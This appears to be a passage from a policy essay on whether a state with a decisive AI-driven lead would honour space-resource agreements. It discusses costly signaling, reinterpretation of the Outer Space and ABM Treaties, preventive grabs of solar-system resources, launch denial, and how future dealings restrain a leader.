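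Some proposals would put off the bargain until the shift was nearly complete. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on the technology's spread. He thinks that they would agree because they would have no alternative, and that the deal would avoid a last-ditch attack. The threat of such an attack gives the United States a good reason to make the promise, but it would not be a reason to keep the promise once its rivals could no longer attack.

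### Signals sent in advance

Even if a promise cannot bind the leader, it might reveal what kind of state the leader is. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways an institution might influence states, by creating commitments and by serving as a costly signal. The signal has to be costly because a state planning to seize the asteroid belt can profess restraint as easily as one that means it.

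Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could use costly signals to reassure rivals that it would not "trample" them, that is, use an AI-enabled advantage to threaten their survival. They take their four kinds of signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). All four can be illustrated with a future leader that wants to convince the others it will stop at its fifth of the asteroid belt.

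The leader could tie its hands by publicly vowing to take no more than its fifth, so that it would be disgraced only if it broke the vow. It could sink costs by giving the other four powers $50 billion now, which it would never get back whatever it did later. It could take on installment costs, which come later, by binding itself to pay for a foreign inspection station every year, whether or not it kept to its fifth. Reducible costs are paid at the start and recovered through later conduct, as with a deposit returned only if the leader keeps its word.

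Signals do seem to influence people under ordinary conditions. Quek's experiments found that all four types of signal improved credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon's *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* found, in a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, that tied hands and sunk costs both affected how they judged a state's resolve. But resolve is a willingness to fight, and a future AI leader has to show that it will hold back from a fight it could win at almost no risk. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs fail as a signal because the risk is so low.

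In the model, the leader may be restrained, with nothing to gain from dominating its rival, or aggressive, with a great deal to gain. The rival cannot tell which it faces and must decide whether to attack before the leader becomes too strong. Suppose that domination is worth 100 to the aggressive leader, that the leader would lose 30 in a preventive war, and that peace is worth zero. The restrained leader will accept a sunk cost of 20 to signal restraint and avoid the war. The aggressive leader will do the same, because it can dominate the rival later for a net gain of 80. The signal therefore doesn't help the rival tell them apart.

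Making the signal more costly makes it worse. The restrained leader would rather face the war than bear a cost above 30. The aggressive leader would bear up to 130, because the signal lets it avoid a war worth −30 and collect 100 later. Only the aggressive leader would therefore send a signal that cost 80. Installment costs have the same defect, since the leader owes them whether it behaves well or badly.

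Tied hands and reducible costs can work in principle because the leader is penalized only if it breaks its word. If the penalty is at least 100, even the aggressive leader holds back, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces, though it still cannot tell. Patell and Guest also find a case in which tied hands would reveal that a leader is aggressive. If an aggressive leader feared a war now less than it feared its rivals catching up, and the penalty was large enough, it would refuse to make the promise.

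It is hard to find a penalty of 100 that would still matter after the leader has won. Voters may not want to punish their government for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if they gain from the breach. Governments punish each other mainly through later dealings, which the leader may no longer need. A deposit held abroad would have to be enormous to deter a country whose economy AI had transformed, and the leader might take it back by force. Premise 3 therefore looks strong for the ordinary tools of diplomacy. It is less certain for more exotic ones, such as escrow schemes beyond the leader's reach, or foreclosure guarantees, which would make the abuse itself nearly impossible.

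Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether it would misuse it. A modest signal might then reassure rivals enough to prevent a war. This does not help much with premise 3, because a promise can be believable enough to prevent a war even if nobody could enforce it after the leader has won.

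They also concede that the harm from a ruined reputation is "unlikely to be zero", even for a state with a decisive advantage. A country that broke its word would have to rule as a tyrant when it might have been admired for its prosperity, and some leaders would mind. They judge that this harm is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself. But they are comparing it with the gains from trampling a rival, and the gain from breaking a space agreement could be much smaller. In the 80% example, suppose the winner counts lasting disgrace as a loss of 0.03. If it values its share at the share's square root, it gains 0.106 by taking the last fifth and will take it. If it uses the tenth root instead, it gains only 0.022 and will leave the last fifth alone.

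## How a dominant power can change a treaty's meaning without leaving it

A dominant power is disgraced for breaking its word only if others think it has done so. It can argue that the agreement allowed what it did. If others accept this reinterpretation, the power has changed what people take the treaty to require without leaving the treaty or changing its text.

A dominant power has good reasons to reinterpret a treaty rather than withdraw from it. Vagts (2001), in *Hegemonic International Law*, observes that a hegemon can find a body of law convenient, "provided that it is suitably adapted", because weaker states need to know what it expects of them and it has to trade. A dominant power that left the Outer Space Treaty would find it harder to object when a rival put a nuclear weapon in orbit or claimed a lunar crater. If it stays in and changes only what the treaty means for its own mining,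 it can still rely on the clauses that restrain other states.

### From a vague word to a new rule

A full reinterpretation has five steps:

1. The treaty contains a term whose meaning the parties never settled.
2. One party announces a reading that suits it.
3. It passes a law or begins a practice based on that reading, and companies and officials come to depend on it.
4. Friendly states adopt the reading, which then no longer looks like one country's opinion.
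5. The remaining parties say nothing, and the first party later cites their silence as consent.

Vagts takes an example of a usefully vague term from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who studied hegemony to justify the Nazi order in Europe. In a 1903 treaty, Cuba agreed that the United States could intervene to maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". Schmitt admired the drafting. The vagueness favored the hegemon, which had the right to decide what the words meant. The United States relied on this arrangement to govern Cuba from 1906 to 1909.

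Nothing in the Outer Space Treaty gives one party the right to impose its interpretation on the others. The parties have formally equal standing to interpret the treaty, and the law of treaties has rules about whose interpretation counts.

### What the Vienna Convention allows

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, and later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". Article 32 lets them use other evidence, such as the negotiating history, to confirm that meaning, or to determine it when Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result.

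The United States never joined the Convention, but both articles bind all states as customary law, according to *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles also apply to treaties older than the Convention, including the Outer Space Treaty.

On paper, the rules protect weaker parties fairly well. Later practice has its full effect only if it shows that the parties as a whole agree, and there is no agreement while any party openly takes a conflicting position. Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction, but the International Law Commission concludes from past cases that such acceptance "is not easily established". In law, a government can therefore block a new reading by objecting in a diplomatic note.

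A weak state may not send a note of protest because it fears a strong one, and it can lose its legal claim as a result. In 1904 France and Siam, now Thailand, agreed on a border that was to follow a watershed. A French map then put the temple of Preah Vihear on the French side, in what is now Cambodia, and Siam did not protest. When a Siamese prince visited the temple in 1930, a French official received him there under the French flag. The prince's daughter later said that a protest would only have given the French an excuse to seize more territory. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Siam had accepted the map, and Cambodia got the temple.

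Practice can also move a treaty's meaning far from its wording. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for the Security Council's main decisions. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, because the Council had long worked on that basis. But at the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, governments voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article that would have let practice modify a treaty. Even so, the International Law Commission repeats a British lawyer's remark that the line between interpreting and modifying a treaty is sometimes "difficult, if not impossible, to fix".

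These protections work best when somebody can apply them. The Outer Space Treaty gives no court that job, and the United States, Russia and China do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Suppose a country without rockets says mining lunar ice is appropriation, and the United States disagrees. Each may act on its own reading, but only the United States can mine, and its mining would lead to equipment, contracts and investors that later negotiators would have to accommodate. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion without American consent, but the opinion would not be binding, even if ignoring it would be embarrassing.

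Without a court, the leader can also apply the rule about silence itself and decide that everyone has agreed. A judge might first ask whether a silent state knew about the practice and had reason to respond.

### The ABM Treaty

In 1985 the United States tried and failed to reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, eventually to 100 interceptors on each side, and Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based in space. In 1983 President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", whose plans included space-based weapons, some using lasers and other technologies not available in 1972.

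On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of systems based on new physical concepts and prohibited only their deployment. This reading became known as the broad interpretation.

The legal argument depended on two passages. Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Supporters of the broad reading took this to cover only the technology of 1972, which would limit Article V's ban to that technology. They placed future devices under Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty. As reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the statement called for the two sides to discuss specific limits if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared.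 *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper defending the broad reading, argues that Statement D would have been superfluous if the treaty's articles already restricted these systems.

On the traditional, narrow reading, the word "currently" suggests that the three components were examples and that the definition covers anything that does the same job. Article V therefore banned space-based lasers as well as space-based rockets. Statement D was still needed because Article V did not ban fixed, land-based systems. The statement stopped either side from deploying a land-based laser without further agreement.

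The day after the broadcast, Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze called the legal issue "ambiguous" in a secret memo to McFarlane, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. The negotiating record showed that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, while the Soviets had resisted and accepted only a limit on deployment. The United States was thus considering a reading closer to the position it had opposed.

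Nitze also saw that the new reading could undermine Washington's accusation that Moscow was building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviets relied on another note, Agreed Statement F, which exempted radars for tracking objects in space. To reject that defence, the Americans had to read Statement F in the light of the whole treaty, which they could not easily do while reading Statement D on its own. Nitze added that the traditional interpretation already allowed everything in the planned five-year, $26 billion programme. He advised reassuring Congress and the allies that SDI would stay within that interpretation.

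His advice largely prevailed. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* recounts that the Soviets said the American programme would violate the treaty if carried out, and that many European NATO members opposed the new reading. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty. Later that month Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep to the narrow one.

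The Senate wanted more than a promise about conduct, because it had approved the treaty based on what officials told it in 1972. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) describes how senators spent months getting the negotiating records from an administration that wanted them to accept the new reading without seeing the evidence. In March 1987 Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the record showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the Senate had understood the treaty to ban this kind of development. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports that he accused Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, of omitting key testimony and contradicting the record.

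Sofaer defended the broad reading in a new study that May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, he conceded that some Nixon administration officials had implied in 1972 that the narrow reading was correct. By then some members of the administration wanted a still wider reading, under which the United States could deploy the new systems as well as test them. An internal document published by the State Department calls one proposal "broader than the broad interpretation".

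Congress then restricted funding for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. In 1988, the Senate approved another arms treaty on the condition that the United States would interpret it as the president and Senate both understood it at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

The attempt stalled at the third step because the government never ran the tests that its reading of the treaty allowed. It could not have reached the later steps either, because important allies objected and the other party protested at once. The two states also had roughly equal military power, and each could answer the other's missile defences with more missiles. The case therefore shows that a great power can fail to change a treaty's meaning, but it is weaker evidence about a power without an equal.

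### Article II and lunar ice

The United States has had much more success establishing its reading of the Outer Space Treaty. Article I grants freedom of use and Article II bans appropriation, but neither settles who owns ice after it is mined.

There is a respectable case that a miner owns what it extracts. A fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea, and both the United States and the Soviet Union kept the lunar samples they brought home. But ice in a lunar crater, unlike fish, does not replenish itself. A company that removes all of it leaves other states only an empty crater to use, and a ban on appropriation "by means of use" seems to prohibit that.

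Congress sided with the miners in 2015 by passing the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which entitles Americans to own, use and sell the resources they extract in space, subject to the country's international obligations. The act includes a disclaimer that the United States does not thereby claim sovereignty over any celestial body. It thus treats Article II as applying to the ground but not to the ore extracted from it.

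In an April 2020 executive order, President Trump declared that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons. He instructed the State Department to seek joint statements and arrangements with other governments on the use of space resources, and to object to any attempt to treat the 1979 Moon Agreement as customary law. On Vagts's account, a hegemon is especially well placed to make such an objection, because a practice that the strongest state rejects can hardly count as general. The Moon Agreement is in force, but fewer than twenty states belong to it.

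Six months later the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also provide for safety zones, areas around an operation where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. The zones are supposed to be temporary, reasonable in size, and respectful of free access, but a zone of reasonable size around a small patch of ice might cover all of it. Barentine and Venkatesan warn that the treaty's own language already favors whoever arrives first, since later arrivals have to avoid interfering with them.

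The Accords are not legally binding, but they could still be evidence of what the treaty means, because the International Law Commission accepts that an agreement on interpretation need not be binding. Such an agreement must, however, include all the parties to the treaty. The Belfer Center's 2026 explainer *The New Space Race* counts more than 60 signatories to the Accords, but Russia and China are not among them.

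Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Japan. The French text of Luxembourg's law says that space resources are "susceptibles d'appropriation", and the French text of Article II uses the same noun, "appropriation", for what states may not do. NASA has also arranged to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, in one case for a dollar. The Belfer Center explains that the aim was to build a legal record.

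Some other states have spoken up. Russian officials criticised the 2015 law, and after the 2020 order a deputy head of Russia's space agency compared American policy to historical seizures of territory. In 2019, Belgium and Greece proposed that the UN should work on an international regime for space resources. A working group of the UN's space committee has been discussing the legal issues since 2021, and its plan runs to 2027. 80,000 Hours calls it slow moving. The committee decides by consensus, so both the United States and critics of its reading can block any principle they oppose.

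In 2026, the American reading is widespread but not established in law. The first three steps are complete and the fourth is well advanced. The fifth might happen through the objectors' own conduct, even if they keep objecting. China plans a lunar base by the mid-2030s. If it mines ice there and treats the ice as its own, its practice will support the American view whatever its diplomats say.

States often settle an unclear rule by acting openly, arguing about it and finding that most of them can accept the result. A dominant power that changes a treaty's meaning this way is therefore not necessarily abusing it. The process is more troubling when the other states could not have refused, or when they accepted a rule for small operations and the dominant power then applied it to enormous ones.

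### Collectors around the Sun

Suppose that one of the five powers in the earlier example has gained an overwhelming lead in AI, and only the Outer Space Treaty limits what it may take. That power launches solar collectors into close orbits around the Sun, without claiming any planet or territory. It says that it is merely using outer space, as Article I permits, and that the light would otherwise go to waste.

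The dominant power's legislature could entitle licensed companies to the solar energy they gather in space. Allies that buy cheap energy from that country could sign a declaration that gathering sunlight does not inherently constitute national appropriation. The dominant power could then announce safety zones around the collectors, because a collision could destroy many of them. Each of these steps has a precedent in the law on lunar ice.

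At first the collectors catch a billionth of the Sun's output, a little over twice the sunlight that reaches Earth, and their number doubles every year. After 20 years they catch about 0.1%, and no other state has lost any light it was using. After 27 years they catch about 13%. They pass a fifth during the following year, and before the end of the thirtieth year they could catch everything except the light the leader lets through to Earth.

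If a government waited to object until it was short of sunlight, it would have been silent for more than 25 years. The leader could then argue, as Cambodia did about the temple as France's successor, that the others had known about the practice and should have objected sooner.

The leader's legal case would still be weak. Use that leaves nothing for anyone else is about as clear an example of appropriation "by means of use" as there could be, and Article I requires that the use of space benefit all countries. Even the wording borrowed from the Accords weakens the leader's case, because saying that extraction is not *inherently* appropriation implies that some extraction might be. An impartial court would probably rule for the other four powers, but they would have no way to bring the leader before one.

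### Having to give reasons

Defenders of international law could reply that a state loses some freedom when it has to justify its reading, because its argument must fit the text and may commit it to things it dislikes. Nitze's memo is good evidence of this. The broad reading would have weakened the American complaint about Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The same pressure exists on the Moon today. If the United States drew a large safety zone around the best ice, China could do the same around the next best, so the United States has a reason to keep its zones small.

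A large enough lead would remove most of this pressure. If only the leader could build the collectors, it could announce that every state is free to gather as much sunlight as it can. The rule would apply to every state without disadvantaging the leader. In 1985, by contrast, the Soviet Union could use an American argument for its own purposes, and the administration needed money from Congress and support from NATO.

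Restraint also meant giving up little in 1985, since the narrow reading allowed all the tests then planned. The need to justify a reading helped to preserve the ABM Treaty's meaning, but when a later administration wanted defences that the treaty plainly prohibited, it gave the required notice and withdrew the United States in 2002.

Forcing a leading state to withdraw openly still has some value, because the year's notice that the Outer Space Treaty requires is much harder to overlook than a gradual change in what "use" means. The warning helps most while other states can still act on it.

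In his Forethought essay, MacAskill proposes working now towards norms for small uses of space resources that would still be good for very large ones. One example is settling which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty. This would counter reinterpretation at its first step by clarifying the vague term. It might not require an amendment, because under the Vienna rules the parties could agree on what Article II means. The International Law Commission holds that good faith would normally prevent any of them from later going back on the agreement.

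Getting states to agree is difficult because those best able to mine the Moon benefit from the present uncertainty, and the UN working group has to reconcile positions that have differed since 2015. An agreement that covered only small uses could even do harm. If it let anyone keep the ice they dig up or the sunlight they catch, a future dominant power could then cite that rule to justify much larger uses.

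A limit on quantity would avoid this. MacAskill suggests that some restrictions might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The parties could similarly agree that nobody may capture more than a millionth of the Sun's output without general approval. In the example above, the collectors would pass that limit in the tenth year, about twenty years before they captured all of the Sun's output. The other states would then know that a breach had occurred, though they would still need a way to respond.

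The drafters would also have to define carefully the total from which each state's share was calculated. The five-power agreement gave each state up to a fifth of the solar system's "reachable" sunlight. The leader could argue that light its collectors had caught close to the Sun was never within the others' reach, and so fell outside the limit.

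## Taking off-world resources early to keep rivals from them

A leader with ordinary wants could be content with its fifth of the Sun's output and still break the five-power agreement because it feared a future rival. It might engage in preventive appropriation, taking sunlight, metal or ice it has no use for so that nobody else could have them later.

### How a grab could make a lead permanent

Tom Davidson makes the economic case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he labels speculative and tentative. He calls it the Grabbing New Resources Argument, separate from his argument that a leading economy might outgrow the others on Earth. A country with a temporary technological, economic or military lead could use it to take most of the solar system's resources. He thinks it could then plausibly secure everything beyond the solar system as well.

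Davidson claims that taking space resources early can make an existing lead permanent, and separately that it can enlarge the lead, but only if space has winner-takes-all dynamics, in which a modest advantage is enough to win nearly everything.

Davidson's example for permanence is a country that has only 25% of Earth's resources but produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. It must get 27 times as much from each unit of resources as everyone else does (0.25 × 27 = 6.75, nine times the others' 0.75). Davidson expects the country to reach the limits of technology eventually and stop growing. The others then catch up, the factor of 27 falls to 1, and the country's share of output returns to 25%.

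Now suppose that the country takes 90% of the solar system's resources while it is still ahead. If those resources are K times as large as Earth's, its share of output after the others catch up is

(0.25 + 0.9K) / (1 + K).

The share is 57.5% if K is 1, 84% if K is 10 and 89% if K is 100. For sunlight, K is about 2.2 billion, so the share is effectively 90%. The other countries have equally good technology by then, but only a ninth as many resources to use it on. MacAskill makes the same point in his Forethought essay, writing that a country or a company could turn a temporary technological advantage into "permanent material superiority".

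Satellites offer a small precedent. According to Phenomenal World (2026), early American dominance led to lasting advantages for private companies. But the United States dominated space governance as well as satellite launches, so the case does not show that arriving first is enough to secure such advantages.

It is less clear whether seizing resources early would also enlarge a country's lead, and Davidson does not try to settle the question. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, especially if the others realised that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. Its lead would then be no larger than before, though its 60% share would now be permanent. But moving first might bring a large advantage, and the country might also credibly promise to respect the others' sovereignty, which would give them less reason to resist.

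### Stone's three stages

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, expects moving first to bring a large advantage. His *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes three successive chances for one actor to take control. The first is to dominate Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone could dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm, and if that fails too, someone could dominate the galaxy by reaching other stars first. Stone guesses that the long-term future is about 70% determined on Earth and 30% in the solar system, with almost nothing left to the galactic stage.

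In the solar system, the first mover's advantage comes from feedback, because solar collectors power the mines that supply material for more collectors. In a 2013 construction plan that Stone draws on, 99% of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year mining effort. He estimates that four years after the feedback begins, the first mover has about 80 times its initial collector area. If it had invested $500 million, a rival starting then would need to invest $40 billion to match it.

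Growth of 80 times in four years means doubling about every eight months, which gives a rough answer to the question Davidson left open. Suppose two blocs with 60% and 40% of world output invest in proportion to their size and grow at this rate until they have used up all the sunlight. If they start together, they finish with 60% and 40% of it. If the larger bloc starts two years earlier, it doubles three times before the other begins. Its advantage grows from 1.5:1 to 12:1, and it finishes with 92% of the sunlight without attacking anyone.

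Stone adds that collectors close to the Sun can shade those farther out. Rivals would therefore keep building closer in until their collectors overheated or melted. The bloc with the best design might end up with most of the light even if it started late.

The larger bloc probably would not get its two years. One reader replied to Stone's post that everyone with the technology would already be racing to grow, because a year's delay would be ruinous. Stone suggested that a country might build its swarm while others were fighting for survival, or pass it off as asteroid mining. But he was only about 20% sure that anyone could hide such a project, and did not think they could hide it for long. Another reader objected that the project would first need a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which is "the opposite of discreet". Stone also conceded that his estimate of 20 to 60 years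 for construction was subjective.

These objections are weaker if only the leader has the technology. Its rivals could see the collectors being built but would be unable to start their own. But Davidson commented on Stone's post that growth on Earth could probably produce a decisive strategic advantage by itself. If so, the leader would take the solar system after it had won, and doing so would mainly make its victory last.

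Stone gives the race to other stars little weight because he thinks whoever controls the Sun's energy can control who leaves the solar system. He imagines two rivals in about 2040. The first sends a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, to build a swarm there and spread onward. The second builds its swarm around the Sun. The spacecraft might take about a century to arrive, and if it relied on lasers from home to slow down, the second rival could block the beam and the spacecraft would fly past its target. Meanwhile, the second rival could use the Sun's power to send out its own probes.

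In a later comment, Stone acknowledged that this may be a minority view. He reads *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* as implying that races to other stars are important, and MacAskill stresses that almost all usable resources lie outside the solar system. Stone and MacAskill may both be right, since states could settle who gets those resources while still inside the solar system. If Stone is right, a ban on interstellar probes would achieve little unless states also agreed on who may use the Sun.

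### Grabbing because the other side might

States may rush to take resources even if none of them wants to dominate. Suppose two states would both rather leave the asteroids alone. Each values both holding back at 4, grabbing alone at 3, both grabbing at 2, and holding back while the other grabs at 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p and grabbing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). It will hold back only if p is at least two thirds.

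The state would need more confidence if a successful grab were permanent, because it could not recover from being left out. If it valued being left out at −10 instead of 0, it would hold back only if it were at least 92% sure that the other side would too. Davidson's argument could therefore make a scramble more likely if governments came to believe it. A clear treaty with good inspections would make one less likely by giving each state more confidence that the other was holding back.

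Taking resources early to keep rivals from them may first become a problem on the Moon. According to a Georgia Tech commentary, countries and companies increasingly view the Moon as prime real estate, and the lack of clear rules could spark an international crisis.

The Scramble for Africa is the obvious historical comparison. Within about two decades in the late nineteenth century, European powers expanded from a few coastal strongholds and divided up most of the continent. In East Africa, a private German colonial organisation acquired a large territory between November 1884 and February 1885. The German government had repeatedly discouraged the organisation, but then took the territory under its protection. Britain, which had relied on its influence over the Sultan of Zanzibar, agreed with Germany to divide the region and later declared protectorates over Uganda and what is now Kenya.

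Historians have usually explained British policy in East Africa as an effort to keep rivals away from the headwaters of the Nile and so protect Egypt, the Suez Canal and the route to India. *The Scramble for East Africa*, which reconsiders British motives between 1884 and 1895, objects that this explanation lacks documentary evidence and does not fit the order of events. It points instead to Anglo-German relations, local treaties and commercial expectations. In this account, rivalry still mattered but Britain also wanted trade, so East Africa is not a clear case of a state taking land only to deny it to others.

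The comparison with space fails most obviously because people lived in Africa. Reid's *Africa's revolutionary nineteenth century and the idea of the 'scramble'* says that millions of Africans experienced profound crisis as Europeans established colonial rule, and that Africans and Europeans also co-opted each other. An asteroid has no inhabitants to conquer or win over, so taking one would be easier and would wrong only the states left out.

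The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 required a power making a new claim on the African coast to establish real authority there, so a state gained by arriving early. The Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, bars claims by occupation. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill calls de facto grabs of space resources "seizers keepers".

No European power was far enough ahead to take all of Africa, so they bargained over it. They also did not keep what they took. Germany lost its East African colony after the First World War, little more than thirty years after acquiring it, because it had lost a war fought mainly in Europe. This is a reason for caution about the claim that seizing resources makes a lead permanent, although no colony gave its owner an advantage close to what most of the Sun's output would give.

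### A secure lead and a reason to hurry

The realist case seems to require a leader so secure that nobody can punish it for ignoring a treaty, yet so worried that a rival will one day catch up that it takes resources just to deny them to that rival. These requirements seem to conflict, because a leader that nobody could ever threaten would have no need to keep the asteroids from anyone.

The conflict disappears if the leader is secure now but may not be later. For example, it might be beyond punishment for the next ten years but unsure about the ten after that. Davidson's country is in this position because it is far ahead but can expect the others to match its technology eventually. It can break a space agreement most safely while it is still dominant, and it may regret waiting. Treaties would then be in most danger from a leader that expected its dominance to end.

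The more likely the leader thinks it is to lose its lead, the more reason it has to act. In Davidson's example, the country's share would fall from 90% to 25% without a grab. If the leader puts the probability of that fall at q, a grab raises its expected share by 0.65q, which is 32.5 percentage points if q is 50% and about 3 points if q is 5%. The leader would weigh this gain against the effort of taking and holding the resources. If its machines made the grab easy, even a small chance of losing its lead could be reason enough to act.

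The window also has to last long enough for the leader to finish. In the earlier example, where the number of collectors doubled every year, catching all of the Sun's light took about 30 years. A leader that lost its technological edge after ten years would be catching only a millionth of that light. It would have a big head start, but it would still have to beat its rivals to the rest. Catching all of the light would take 20 years at Stone's rate and two and a half years at one doubling a month, so a ten-year lead in AI might be ample or far too short, depending on how fast machines in space can multiply.

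If the lead is permanent, no rival will be able to take the resources later, so the leader has no preventive reason to take them early. It may still want them for their own sake, but it loses little by honouring the agreement until it has a use for more than its share. An agreement might therefore last longer under a permanent lead than under a temporary one. This would give the other parties little comfort, because the leader could drop the agreement as soon as its wants changed.

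### Holding resources or blocking launches

Resources that the leader has no use for bring it no return while it guards them. The asteroid belt contains more than a million bodies over a kilometre across, in a ring about a billion kilometres wide, and a patrol ship could be months away from a trespasser. A reader of Stone's post added that radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets weigh against permanent dominance by one actor. Guarding might take little effort if machines built their own replacements. Sunlight is easier to hold than asteroids because any light a collector catches is unavailable to others.

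Seizing off-world resources could provoke the attack that the leader hoped to prevent. Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. He suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, but Powell's commitment problem applies here, because the resources would give the leader the power to break that promise. The danger of attack would be greatest at the start, when the leader had revealed its aim but gained little from it.

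Instead of patrolling the solar system, the leader could try to stop its rivals from leaving Earth. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, examines one way to do this. An actor could first send self-sustaining machines beyond Earth, then release huge numbers of millimetre-sized pellets into low orbit, so that rockets launched later would be unlikely to get through.

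If a rocket faces an average of E fatal collisions on its way through, its chance of surviving is e^(−E). Moorhouse estimates E today at about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in every 2 million launches. At E = 10, only about one rocket in 22,000 would survive, and a country would need some 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through. By his formula, reaching E = 10 would take about 59,000 tonnes of pellets, roughly thirty times the payload the world launched in 2024. His note gives 6,000 tonnes, apparently because of an error converting kilograms to tonnes. At $1,000 a kilogram, launching 59,000 tonnes would cost $59 billion.

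Even that is a worst case, because it assumes that every hit is fatal. Moorhouse thinks the real amount could be 10 to 1,000 times larger, and that better shielding could defeat the plan altogether. Other states would also see it coming, because launch sites are hard to hide, and the sites are easy to sabotage. The pellets would wreck satellites indiscriminately, which would encourage the rest of the world to unite against the culprit. Moorhouse points out that a culprit able to defeat such a coalition could have taken control of Earth directly, without the debris.

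There may be better ways to block launches. *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, a shorter version of the note, mentions that militaries already think about stopping missiles just after launch. A reader proposed a grid of satellites armed with lasers and interceptors. A rocket climbing out of Earth's gravity is fragile and easy to hit, while a weapon in orbit only has to fall at the right angle. But the defender would have to spread its satellites around the planet, and a rival could launch everything at once from one place.

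A blockade would be easier if space had chokepoints. Ancona (2025), in *“Astropolitics” and weaponisation of space*, describes Everett Dolman's theory, in which one state dominates Earth by controlling strategic areas in space, such as the Lagrange points, where a spacecraft can keep its position relative to two larger bodies with little fuel. But Moorhouse notes that spacecraft leaving Earth can take many routes that bypass any single point.

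A blockade would be hard to justify as an interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty. If the leader shot down other countries' rockets, it would clearly be denying them the free use of space that Article I grants, even though it would not be appropriating anything. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that access to space could come to depend on military superiority, and that when states use weapons to control access, many others lose it entirely.

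A blockade also works only while the leader can stop its rivals' launches, so it cannot by itself preserve an advantage after they catch up. But it could prolong that advantage and give the leader more time to take the resources it wants to hold afterwards.

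## The case that a leader keeps agreements because its lead may end

A leader that expects its rivals to catch up has a reason to take resources early, but it also has a reason to keep its promises. Once they catch up, it will need treaties as much as they do, and the states it cheated may remember. The realist argument is based only on how much other states can punish the leader while its lead lasts, but they can punish it more if the lead ends.

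### From the trenches to postwar settlements

The best-known work on how the prospect of future dealings restrains behavior now is *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) by the American political scientist Robert Axelrod. He invited game theorists to enter computer programs in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. It also won a second, larger tournament, although the entrants knew the results of the first.

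Axelrod found the same pattern on the Western Front in the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often avoided doing serious harm because each could retaliate the next day. A dominant leader's rivals can't retaliate, so another of his examples fits better. When a manufacturer starts to go bankrupt, even its best customers find excuses not to pay, because they don't expect to need it again. A leader with a permanent lead is in the same position. A leader whose lead may end is more like a customer who would be wise to pay because the failing supplier could recover and one day be the only one left.

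States that win great wars face a similar choice. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, when victory had given one state a "windfall" of power. The winner could dominate the other states, withdraw, or build an order they would accept. To build that order, it had to convince weaker states that it would neither dominate nor abandon them. Winners increasingly tried to do this through institutions that limited their own use of power. In exchange, the weaker states agreed to rules that favored the winner.

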